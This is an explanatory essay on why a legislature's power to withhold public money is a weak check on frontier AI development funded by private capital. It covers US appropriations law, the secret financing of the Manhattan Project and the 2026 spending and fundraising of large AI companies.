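# Why the legislative power of the purse is a weak check on privately funded AI

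## The power of the purse and the argument about private money

The power of the purse is a legislature's control over taxes and public spending. In the United States, Congress holds this power and uses it to restrain the executive, which consists of the president and the departments and agencies that answer to the president. An agency can do little if it cannot pay its staff or contractors, so a legislature that comes to think a government programme is dangerous, or just badly explained, can simply stop funding it.

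Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, does not fit this picture well. Companies build it and pay for it mostly with private capital, which comes from investors, lenders, company profits and customers rather than the Treasury. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, a company training a new model does not need Congress to vote it money. This is the basis for the argument that refusing public money is a weak way to make AI safe or to oversee it. Judging that argument requires understanding what the law lets Congress do with money and when private money becomes public.

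### The constitutional rule

Under Article I, section 9, clause 7 of the Constitution, "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury" except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that allows officials to draw money from the Treasury for stated purposes.

The Supreme Court held in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024) that a law counts as an appropriation if it "authorizes expenditures from a specified source of public money for designated purposes". Trade associations for payday lenders had challenged the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that draws its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The bureau's director decides each year how much it needs, up to a cap of about $734 million in fiscal year 2022, without needing a new vote in Congress.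 The associations argued that this was not an appropriation, but the Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that an appropriation need not fix an exact sum and need not expire, except for money to support an army, which the Constitution limits to two years at a time. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that under this reading Congress could let public spending come from entirely private funds, as Roll Call reported in *Supreme Court upholds financial agency's novel funding structure* (2024).

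Congress usually "authorizes" an activity in one law and appropriates money for it in another, according to the National Constitution Center's commentary on the clause. Creating an agency or approving a programme does not by itself let anyone spend money.

The standard theory of the power of the purse comes from Kate Stith's 1988 article "Congress' Power of the Purse". Stith derived two principles from the Constitution. Under the Principle of the Public Fisc, any money that any part of the government receives, from any source, is public money. Under the Principle of Appropriations Control, nobody may spend public money without the legislature's permission. Together, they mean that an official whom Congress has refused money cannot get around the refusal by finding another donor. Price (2026), in *Public Functions and Private Resources*, accepts both principles for work that needs staff and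 equipment, such as enforcing laws, fighting wars and paying benefits. But Price thinks that Stith overlooked a class of presidential powers that need no money. For example, a president can sign a pardon alone, so Congress cannot prevent it by withholding funds.

Two old statutes give the principles force. Since 1849, an official who receives money for the government has had to deposit it in the Treasury unless another law provides an exception. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or promise money without an appropriation. A knowing and wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison, according to *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. It is unsettled how well these rules are holding. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes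 President Donald Trump's challenge to Congress's control of spending as historically aggressive, and the litigation over it as unusually large.

### Refusal, information and leverage

Control of money gives a legislature at least three separate powers, which people who praise the power of the purse often fail to distinguish. It can stop a programme by refusing to fund it. It can learn about a programme, because the people seeking money for it have to explain it. And it can bargain by attaching conditions to the money it grants.

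A funding cutoff is a legislature's refusal or withdrawal of public money in order to stop an activity. Congress tried one in the 1980s with the Boland Amendment, which barred the use of government funds to support the Contras, an anti-communist rebel group in Nicaragua. A spending rider is a clause in an appropriations law that forbids officials to use funds for a named purpose. Since fiscal year 2015, for example, a rider has barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct certain states' medical marijuana laws. One provision can be both, as the Boland Amendment was, because "funding cutoff" describes a provision's aim and "spending rider" its legal form. In *The President's Power of the Purse*, a 1989 reply to Stith, Sidak complained that Congress had discovered it could intimidate the executive by repeating the seven words "Provided, that no funds shall be spent".

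A cutoff can also take effect late, because a programme denied new funds may keep running on its unobligated balance, the appropriated money that officials have not yet committed to any contract or payment. For example, an agency that has received $10 million and signed contracts for $7 million has an unobligated balance of $3 million. According to the GAO glossary, if Congress set no time limit on the money, the agency carries the balance forward indefinitely, unless Congress takes it back, or unless the agency's head or the president finds the purpose fulfilled and two years pass without a payment.

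Some of the information comes from agencies' yearly requests for money. Most agencies are funded for one year at a time, which, in the Supreme Court's words, "forces them to regularly implore Congress" for more. The framers also required the government, in the second half of clause 7, to publish a regular account of what it receives and spends. Justice Joseph Story wrote in 1840 that the people should know what money the government spends, for what purposes and by whose authority. But the National Constitution Center notes that Congress has largely handed the accounting to the executive, and that the annual budget process leaves out certain national security spending. The centre also doubts that a court would enforce the duty to publish.

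Leverage has the longest history. In his dissent in the consumer bureau case, Alito describes how the English Parliament used it against the Stuart kings. When James I wanted tax revenue in 1621, the Commons offered a moderate sum but insisted that he deal with their grievances first. In 1628 they refused Charles I any funds until he accepted the Petition of Right, which demanded an end to forced loans and to taxes without Parliament's consent. The Commons could bargain only because the kings needed the money.

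In a much smaller case, members of the US Congress used the annual defence policy bill in 2025 to seek video of military strikes on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs from Venezuela. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not supplied the video to their satisfaction. The bill would withhold a quarter of his travel budget until the armed services committees of both chambers received the unedited footage, as Army Times reported in *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025). NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos* quotes the condition, under which "not more than 75 percent may be obligated or expended" of the money for travel by the secretary's office until then. The president signed the bill on 18 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The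 condition was not a spending rider in the sense used here, because the law authorised appropriations rather than making them, but it worked in the same way.

David Dayen, executive editor of the magazine *The American Prospect*, thought the threat was feeble. The committees that were to receive the video were already being shown it, and three quarters of the travel money was never at risk. Dayen argued that Congress could have withheld all the travel money, or tied weapons upgrades or barracks construction to the video's release. On the day the bill passed the Senate, Senate Republicans blocked a separate attempt to make the Pentagon release footage of one disputed strike to all of Congress and the public, as Fox News reported in *Hegseth says Pentagon will not release full, unedited video*. Dayen's complaint is about political will, and it seems fair as far as it goes. But it also shows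 that the force of a condition on money depends on how much the money matters to whoever would lose it, so Congress has no such leverage over an official or company that wants nothing from the Treasury.

### Where private money becomes public

Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration tried to get around the Boland Amendment with private money. Staff of the National Security Council secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to the Contras. They also solicited contributions from private donors and foreign governments. Much of this went through "the Enterprise", a nominally private organisation that the officials controlled. As Price recounts it, their theory was that Congress had cut off only appropriated funds, and these were contributions.

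A joint committee of the House and Senate investigated and rejected the theory. It reasoned that the theory would let a president raise private money for armies and weapons after Congress had refused to fund them. The committee conceded that the Constitution did not stop the president from urging other countries to give money to the Contras directly. But it said the Constitution did bar the government from receiving and spending such money without an appropriation, including through a private body whose spending the government could direct.

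Courts and government lawyers have drawn a similar line in more ordinary cases. In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration wanted buses for Dulles airport near Washington. It waived certain landing fees for airlines on condition that they paid into a supposedly separate trust fund, which bought the buses. A federal appeals court held in 1984 that the fees belonged to the Treasury and that the agency had given itself $3 million without asking Congress. Justice Department lawyers had applied the same principle four years earlier, concluding that money counts as received when an agency could have taken possession of it and keeps the discretion to direct its use, even if no official ever touches it.

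A company that sells shares and spends the proceeds on its own computers seems to fall on the far side of this line. The government never had a claim to the money, and the company keeps what it buys. If the president persuades or frightens the company into building something, the president has influenced the spending, but it is much harder to say that the government has received anything. Price describes several recent arrangements in this area, including Japan's pledge, made under threat of tariffs, of $550 billion for investments in the United States that the president would direct. Price argues that once funds come under presidential control, they are government resources and any legal limits on spending apply to them. Price also wants courts to scrutinize regulatory deals that give the government free services. The difficult question is how much control turns influence into possession,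 and much of the argument about AI depends on the answer.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A funding cutoff stops an activity only if the activity needs Treasury money that it cannot replace.
2. Frontier AI gets nearly all of its money elsewhere.
3. The executive can direct that private money without any appropriation for the purpose.
4. So a funding cutoff neither stops the development of frontier AI nor ends the executive's use of it.

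A government "directs" capital when it influences where private money goes, or how people use what that money buys, without supplying the money itself.

The conclusion concerns only Congress's power to refuse public money. Congress can still tax a company or pass a law that forbids what the company is doing. The Supreme Court has said that the Appropriations Clause limits how Congress uses its powers over the purse and is not their source, and the power to tax reaches private money directly. Someone could accept all four lines of the argument and still believe that Congress could stop frontier AI tomorrow by statute, but not merely by withholding public money. The other uses of the purse are also weaker against a company that never asks for public money, though, because it submits no budget request and accepts no conditions.

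A little arithmetic makes the dependence on money plainer. Call the public share *s*: the fraction of an activity's money that comes from the Treasury. Call the replacement rate *r*: the fraction of withdrawn public money that private or other funders make good. If Congress withdraws everything, the activity loses

*s* × (1 − *r*)

of its budget. A programme that lives wholly on the Treasury and has no other friends (*s* = 1, *r* = 0) loses all of it. An activity with a public share of 5 per cent, half of which other funders would replace, loses 2.5 per cent, and most managers could absorb that. These are invented numbers, and the formula treats every dollar as interchangeable, which dollars sometimes are not.

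The argument would fail if public money turned out to be a large share of frontier AI's funding once every contract, loan and tax break was counted. It could also fail with a low *s*. If the small public part paid for something that no private funder could buy, cutting it off might still halt the work.

The claim about directing private money would be false if the executive could get what it wants from frontier AI only by paying for it, because a cutoff does end purchases. It would also be false if directing capital required a large staff, because Congress pays the staff. Price points out that even people who work for the government without pay use computers and phones that require an appropriation. Courts might also decide that private money under close presidential direction has become public money, which would make it subject to Congress's limits on spending. None of these objections affects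 the claim that a cutoff cannot stop development, which rests only on premises 1 and 2. The executive might lose its use of frontier AI while the companies went on building it.

That leaves the first premise, which may be the most open to challenge of the three, though it sounds like a truism. It assumes that withholding public money can hurt only those who receive it. But if a company needs an official's approval to proceed, and Congress forbids the official to spend anything on giving approvals, the company is blocked even if it has never taken a dollar from the Treasury.

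## How the atomic bomb was paid for

Nobody could have built the atomic bomb with private money in the 1940s. The weapon had no market, and companies built its factories for the government. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington State in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar. The public share of the Manhattan Project was therefore close to 1 and its replacement rate close to 0, so a funding cutoff would have removed almost the whole budget. If a legislature can ever stop a dangerous technology by refusing money, Congress should have been able to stop this one. It never tried, because hardly any of its members knew what the money was for.

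### From $6,000 to half a billion dollars

The first government money was $6,000, which the Army and Navy supplied in February 1940 so that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard could buy materials for experiments at Columbia University. That summer the work passed to the National Defense Research Committee, a new body under the engineer Vannevar Bush, who later moved it into the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development. Some of the committee's money came from an emergency fund that Congress had given the president. In the First Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1945, Congress paid $289.33 in leftover claims against the committee's share of that fund.

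In the autumn of 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to go into production without further permission. Roosevelt indicated that he could find the money, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. That was believable while the sums were small. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's report on the project, recounts a December meeting, attended by a Bureau of the Budget official, at which Bush put the cost of research and pilot plants at four or five million dollars. Two days later the committee overseeing uranium work gave Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his electromagnetic experiments, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information.

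Factories would cost far more. A committee under the physicist Arthur Compton had estimated in November that separating the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, which turned out to be much too low. Bush wanted the Army to take over once full-scale construction began, and in 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers did, setting up the Manhattan District that gave the project its name. The Corps was a good place to conceal a large building programme because it was already putting up bases and munitions plants all over the country.

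By the end of that year the project needed more money than a president could find in a spare fund. In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked Roosevelt to include at least $315 million for it in his estimates to Congress early in 1943. Roosevelt approved $500 million on 28 December, which Atomic Archive treats as the natural result of commitments he had made in January. But he could only approve a plan to spend money that Congress had already appropriated or would appropriate later, and Bush's request to include the project in the estimates suggests that the people running it understood this.

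President Harry Truman put the bomb's cost at two billion dollars when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Figures in official histories vary, largely because they cover different periods. They are roughly $1.9 billion through the end of 1945 and $2.2 billion through the end of 1946, when a civilian agency took over.

### A $100 appropriation

The usual story is that in 1944 Congress hid $800 million for the bomb in one vague line of a military spending bill. Catie Edmondson, who covered Congress for the *New York Times*, reconstructed the episode from diaries, memoirs and Army records, and discussed it in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024). She says officials first used money that Congress had appropriated for other things. By 1944 they feared Germany might be ahead and decided this was no longer enough, so they asked Congress for money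 specifically for the bomb. Congressional leaders hid it under the heading "Expediting Production".

The heading does appear in the Military Appropriation Act, 1945, but the sum beside it is $100. The U.S. Congress passed the Act for the fiscal year starting in July 1944, and it became law on 28 June 1944. When Edmondson's story first appeared, she had found a report of the hearings but not the bill, which a graduate student in London later sent her. Understanding how $100 could help pay for atomic factories requires reading several parts of the Act together.

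The Secretary of War could spend the money on equipment, buildings, land, machinery for private plants and the training of workers, or on anything else he thought would speed up military production. Congress excused him from an old law that required the government to advertise for bids, and from another that required the Army to send Congress detailed estimates before it put up permanent buildings. The second exemption probably made it easier to build whole towns in secret. He also didn't need the president's approval for each project.

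Section 19 of the Act kept military appropriations for fiscal year 1944 available for another year and merged the new appropriations with them under the same headings, so the $100 was added to whatever Expediting Production had left. Congress presumably appropriated the $100 to keep the heading and its generous terms in force. It gave the same token amount to special field exercises and to the Chief of Staff's emergency fund.

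Section 3 let officials, with the budget director's approval, transfer up to 10 per cent of most of that year's military appropriations to others, but they could not increase the receiving account by more than 10 per cent. For a $100 appropriation, that limit was $10. Even if Congress meant 10 per cent of the merged account, the account would have had to hold $8 billion already to receive $800 million. Transfers may have helped, but it seems likelier that old balances and the Corps of Engineers' money covered most of the cost in the second half of 1944.

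Congress knew that the old balances were large. Section 3 also allowed the War Department to take up to $6.42 billion in unobligated balances from eight accounts, the first of them Expediting Production, and spend it on the Army's pay and other finance costs. So the leaders of Congress may have helped the bomb project in 1944 mainly by leaving enough old money in place and making sure nobody asked about it. This is an inference, because the Act does not give the size of the balance, but it fits the text of the Act better than a secret vote of $800 million in new money does.

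The War Department section of the supplemental act of December 1944 added nothing to Expediting Production. In February 1945 the department told a House subcommittee that the account was short and asked permission to transfer money into it. Congress agreed in the First Deficiency Appropriation Act, 1945, which topped up accounts partway through the year. The act let officials add a further 35 per cent to Expediting Production from other military accounts, and it raised both of the 10 per cent limits in section 3 to 20 per cent. Since 35 per cent of $100 is only $35, Congress must have been counting from the whole merged account.

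Truman signed that law on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after becoming president and on the same day that Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed him fully on the bomb. In July, the U.S. Congress's *Military Appropriation Act, 1946* (1945) listed another $100 under the same heading. The first atomic test took place thirteen days later.

This arrangement was probably lawful, at least for the money from Expediting Production. Unlike the Reagan officials who tried to finance the Contras without an appropriation, the managers of the Manhattan Project had one, and its purpose was broad enough to include a bomb factory. It also seems to pass the Supreme Court's later test for an appropriation. But a member of Congress could have read every word of the Act without learning that the project existed, so compliance with the Appropriations Clause did very little to inform the members whose consent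 the clause requires.

Members of Congress could control what they knew about. In the same Act, they forbade the War Department to pay civilians overseas to paint war scenes or portraits, barred pay for any supervisor who timed government employees with a stopwatch, and limited one office's spending on newspapers to $3,500. These provisions all applied to a department that was spending tens of millions of dollars a month on the atomic bomb, which almost no members had heard of.

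### The seven who knew

On 18 February 1944, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Republican leader Joseph Martin. On 10 June, less than three weeks before the Military Appropriation Act became law, Stimson and Bush met Alben Barkley and Wallace White, who led the two parties in the Senate, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, who sat on its Appropriations Committee.

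Some accounts put the amount the officials wanted at $600 million, and others at $800 million. The Act doesn't show which is right, since neither sum appears under Expediting Production. Either is plausible as the cost of about a year's work at the project's rate of spending at the time.

According to Edmondson, the officials asked the legislators to hide the funds and then to discourage any questions or debate about them. Marshall's presence made a strong impression in the House, and Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed that the general could not come to the Senate meeting. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" until that day.

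The secret still nearly got out. Speaker Rayburn told a historian that he once found one of the seven talking to a reporter, and that the man looked guilty when he saw him. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did. Edmondson looked through both chambers' debates on the bill and found nobody who questioned the line. One senator objected to a provision that he thought had nothing to do with military spending.

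The seven could not share what they had learned, so the other members of Congress were relying on their judgment without knowing that they had been asked for it. The arrangement could still reasonably be defended as a kind of consent. The seven came from both parties, their colleagues had chosen most of them as leaders, and the country was at war. The alternative was to tell more than five hundred people about a weapon that the enemy might also be building. But Edmondson had the impression that the officials' deference to Congress was partly for show, and that their private attitude was closer to needing money and supposing that they had to tell somebody.

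That attitude reflects poorly on the officials, but it is good evidence that the power of the purse mattered. If Stimson had already had all the money he needed, he probably would not have told even seven legislators.

### Patterson and Engel

Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, supervised the Expediting Production money. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated 25 February, he told Stimson that getting money from Congress while protecting the secret was "a constant problem." When the department asked for new appropriations, he explained, its officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations and said it was the reason for the large requests under the Corps of Engineers and Expediting Production. Patterson and Marshall had both testified in closed sessions, off the record.

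Members had also been hearing about the project from their constituents. It employed 120,000 people, the department had struggled to recruit them, and there were rumours of waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported that Congress was growing impatient with the project's size and cost, and because members could find out "nothing officially" about its nature. Ordinary members had learned almost nothing from the budget, and much of what they knew came from gossip about the project's construction.

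Two weeks before he wrote the memo, Patterson and General Richards asked the House subcommittee on deficiencies for the transfers. In a closed session, they said that the Manhattan District needed more money and that its project was most secret, undertaken at the president's direction and most important to winning the war. Asked about the cost, they said they had spent $1.2 billion. They declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee showed no sign of opposing the request.

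Aides to the committees later denied that anyone had ever mentioned the bomb there, which seems to conflict with Patterson's account. Both could be true, because Patterson wrote of mentioning a "project" and never claimed that he had told the subcommittees what it would produce. Off-the-record testimony would also have left the aides with little to check their memories against. If Patterson did not tell the subcommittees what the project was for, they approved the money knowing only its name and cost.

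Truman had tried to find out more as head of a special Senate committee that investigated waste in war production. The committee decided to visit the plant at Pasco, Washington, where the project was making plutonium, but the War Department refused. In June 1943 Stimson telephoned Truman to say that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and Truman told him that he did not need to hear any more. It is a little surprising that the head of an investigating committee gave way so quickly, even to a Secretary of War in the middle of a world war.

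Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee on military appropriations, was more persistent. He liked to turn up at military sites at his own expense to look for waste, and early in 1944 he insisted on visiting the project at once. Patterson talked him out of it, "at least for the time being". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, that Stimson had once asked him how to keep a congressman who was threatening to reveal the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee to the Senate from going there.

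By February 1945 Engel was angry and had written to Stimson. John Taber, another Republican on the Appropriations Committee, warned Patterson that Engel resented the department's refusal to give him any details. On 24 February Patterson, Groves and an aide met Taber, Engel and a third Republican, Richard Wigglesworth, in Taber's office. According to the War Department memo, Patterson began by telling Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer.

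Patterson then described the project without revealing its purpose. He said it was the department's most secret and most important project, that Bush and other highly qualified people supported it, and that some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work. Patterson supervised the project's money, but he told the three congressmen who had to provide it that he did not know the nature of the project himself, which may or may not have been strictly true.

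Engel replied that as a member of the Appropriations Committee he had a duty to ask how the department was spending public money. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found "most friendly", suggested a compromise in which Engel would see a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated that this might be enough, though he still very much wanted to visit the site in Tennessee.

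Patterson needed a decision from Stimson by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the deficiency bill on Wednesday. He recommended showing Engel the breakdown, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. He also suggested asking the Speaker, the other leaders and the chairmen of the two appropriations committees about having two senators and two congressmen visit the two main installations. The leaders would choose the visitors for their "outstanding discretion and reliability".

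Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a handful of colleagues. Edmondson believes Roosevelt approved the trip but died before it took place, so Truman had to approve it again. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought and warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.

### What Engel could have done

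The appropriations process did not stop the bomb, and it left most of Congress uninformed, but the people running the project had to keep asking for money. Each request meant another closed session in which somebody might object. In February 1945 the department needed new authority by a particular date, and Engel could make trouble for the bill that would grant it, so an under secretary and a general went to Taber's office on a Saturday. Truman's committee could hold hearings and embarrass people, but it had no money to withhold, and the department turned it away. The comparison is imperfect because Truman also gave up much more easily than Engel did.

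If Engel had rejected the cost breakdown and taken his complaint to the House floor that Wednesday, he could have demanded an investigation. But the House would have had to vote for one, and its leaders in both parties, who already knew about the bomb and had agreed to protect it, would almost certainly have defeated him.

The bill itself gave him a better opportunity. House rules generally allow a single member to object to a clause in an appropriations bill that changes existing law, as the clause raising the transfer limits from 10 to 20 per cent did. The leaders could have asked the House to waive the rule, but they might have had to explain why the War Department needed the change so badly.

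Even a successful objection would probably not have stopped the project. The department would still have had the Corps of Engineers' money, the contracts it had already signed and whatever transfers the old limits allowed. The main plants were already running. Engel might have delayed the project by some weeks while Patterson looked for money elsewhere. To stop it, he would have needed a majority willing to cut off the funds, and he could hardly have won one without being able to say what the money was for.

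The most serious threat Engel could make was to expose the secret. Germany and Japan would have learned a good deal from a speech asking why the Army had spent $1.2 billion on a project whose main sites no congressman could enter. But Engel could not judge how much harm the speech would do, because nobody would tell him what the Army was making. For someone who wanted to win the war, that uncertainty was a strong reason to keep quiet and accept the tour.

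## Who pays for frontier AI

The Treasury provided almost all the money for the atomic bomb, but the case against relying on the power of the purse rests on the assumption that it provides almost none of the money for frontier AI. No company or government office publishes a full account of what frontier AI costs and who pays for it, so the assumption can only be tested with a rough account assembled from company forecasts, share sales and federal programmes. A rough account is enough because the private sums are so much larger than the public ones.

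### The four largest builders

Most of the money goes into data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. The largest builders are Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta (which owns Facebook). For 2026, they forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The total is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026).

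The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a tally of their quarterly results. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon told investors that the majority of its $220 billion was for AWS, the division that rents out computing power. In the third quarter, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion (65 per cent) of Amazon's $78.7 billion, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. AWS also runs websites and stores business records unrelated to AI. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter and said that the "vast majority" went on technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI, but some of those computers are probably used to choose advertisements and search results. The middle of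 the combined forecast, $730 billion, is therefore too high for these four companies' spending on frontier AI, but it leaves out other builders, such as Oracle and SpaceX.

Until recently the four companies could pay for most of this out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. A year later it had fallen to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "We can fund this plan", and he is probably right. But these companies are starting to need outside money, as the AI labs always have.

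### OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A group of banks had also agreed to lend OpenAI up to about $4.7 billion, but it had not borrowed any of this when the round closed, IT Brief UK reported. OpenAI's revenue was then $2 billion a month, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). By October its revenue was nearing $70 billion, presumably at an annual rate, according to Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026).

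OpenAI's next funding round went less well. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to about $20 billion in October, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). By early November it had reportedly secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). In December it was still looking for the rest and had postponed going public until the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report in which a financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest.

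Revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The company reported a loss of $80 billion for the same six months, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflected the increase in the notes' value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion.

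On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company had raised in one before, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of it should have gone to the company, since Anthropic (2026) had announced that existing shareholders were offering less than 3 per cent of the shares. Anthropic had also arranged a private sale of $26 billion in shares. Before the two sales it held at least $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it should now have more than $200 billion.

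### From investor to chip maker

An investor who buys new shares in Anthropic is mostly paying for computers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, about 60 per cent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure for research, and another $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Much of that goes to cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which own the data centres. The cloud providers buy chips from Nvidia or design their own, and the chip designers pay a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them.

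Some suppliers also invest in the AI companies that buy from them. Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic, has invested $8 billion in its convertible notes and agreed to lend it more as Amazon delivers computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. The $26 billion private sale went to companies in the AI chip supply chain, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). Adding up every investment, cloud bill and chip order would therefore count many dollars two or three times. Capital spending is a better measure because it records the purchase of the buildings and machines themselves.

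Several groups could cut off this money, and OpenAI's shareholders have come closest. By holding back, they forced the company to accept a smaller round and a lower price. But Faisal attributes their reluctance to OpenAI's valuation and its need for cash, and there is no sign that anyone refused because the technology was dangerous. Investors also lose much of this power once they have paid. Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An outside shareholder who dislikes what the company is doing can sell, but the company keeps the money it has already raised.

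Lenders have more influence over the data centres. Meta has committed to pay only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished buildings. Other investors and lenders must provide the remaining $33 billion. If they lost confidence, Meta would have to pay for the projects itself or build less.

Suppliers could withhold money or machines. Amazon will provide $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. OpenAI has partly protected itself by using five cloud providers and chips from several designers (listed by Converge Digest), but many of those designers depend on TSMC.

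Anthropic's customers may have the most direct power over the company. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has also signed computing contracts worth $630 billion by Tully's count, and it must pay 70 per cent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Other estimates run as high as $800 billion, partly because they count different leases. A sudden fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic far more than any vote in Congress on the federal budget.

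### Comparison with the Manhattan Project

Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945, so in today's money the Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion comes to

$1.9 billion × 18 ≈ $34 billion.

The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend the cost of the Manhattan Project every fifteen days. Anthropic's public share sale raised more than twice the project's cost.

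Comparing shares of national output is fairer, because the economy of the 1940s was much smaller. The United States produced about $820 billion in goods and services over the four years from 1942 to 1945, when the project did nearly all of its spending. It will produce about $32 trillion in 2026.

- Manhattan Project: $1.9 billion ÷ $820 billion ≈ 0.23 per cent
- The four companies in 2026: $730 billion ÷ $32,000 billion ≈ 2.3 per cent

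As a share of output, the companies are spending ten times as much as the Manhattan Project did. This overstates the gap somewhat, because part of their spending is abroad or unrelated to AI, and because the project's share was higher in its most expensive year, at about 0.4 per cent. Even if only half of the companies' $730 billion counts, their share is nearly three times the project's in that year. Private capital can pay for this because frontier AI, unlike the bomb, has hundreds of millions of customers, and investors expect it to gain more.

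### Federal contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon could spend much less. If it had paid Anthropic the full amount in the first nine months of 2026, the payment would have been 0.6 per cent of the company's revenue for that period.

In February 2026 Anthropic failed to agree with the Pentagon on a long-term deal for military use of its models. The dispute concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to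 label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI. Anthropic challenged the government in court. About a week after Trump's order, Anthropic was still offering the military its models "at nominal cost", which suggests that it had little need for the money.

Anthropic's loss of its federal customers is the closest thing to a funding cutoff that a frontier AI company has faced, although the president imposed it, not Congress. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by early June, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, and in late May investors gave it another $65 billion. The company kept growing very quickly despite the loss, though its revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

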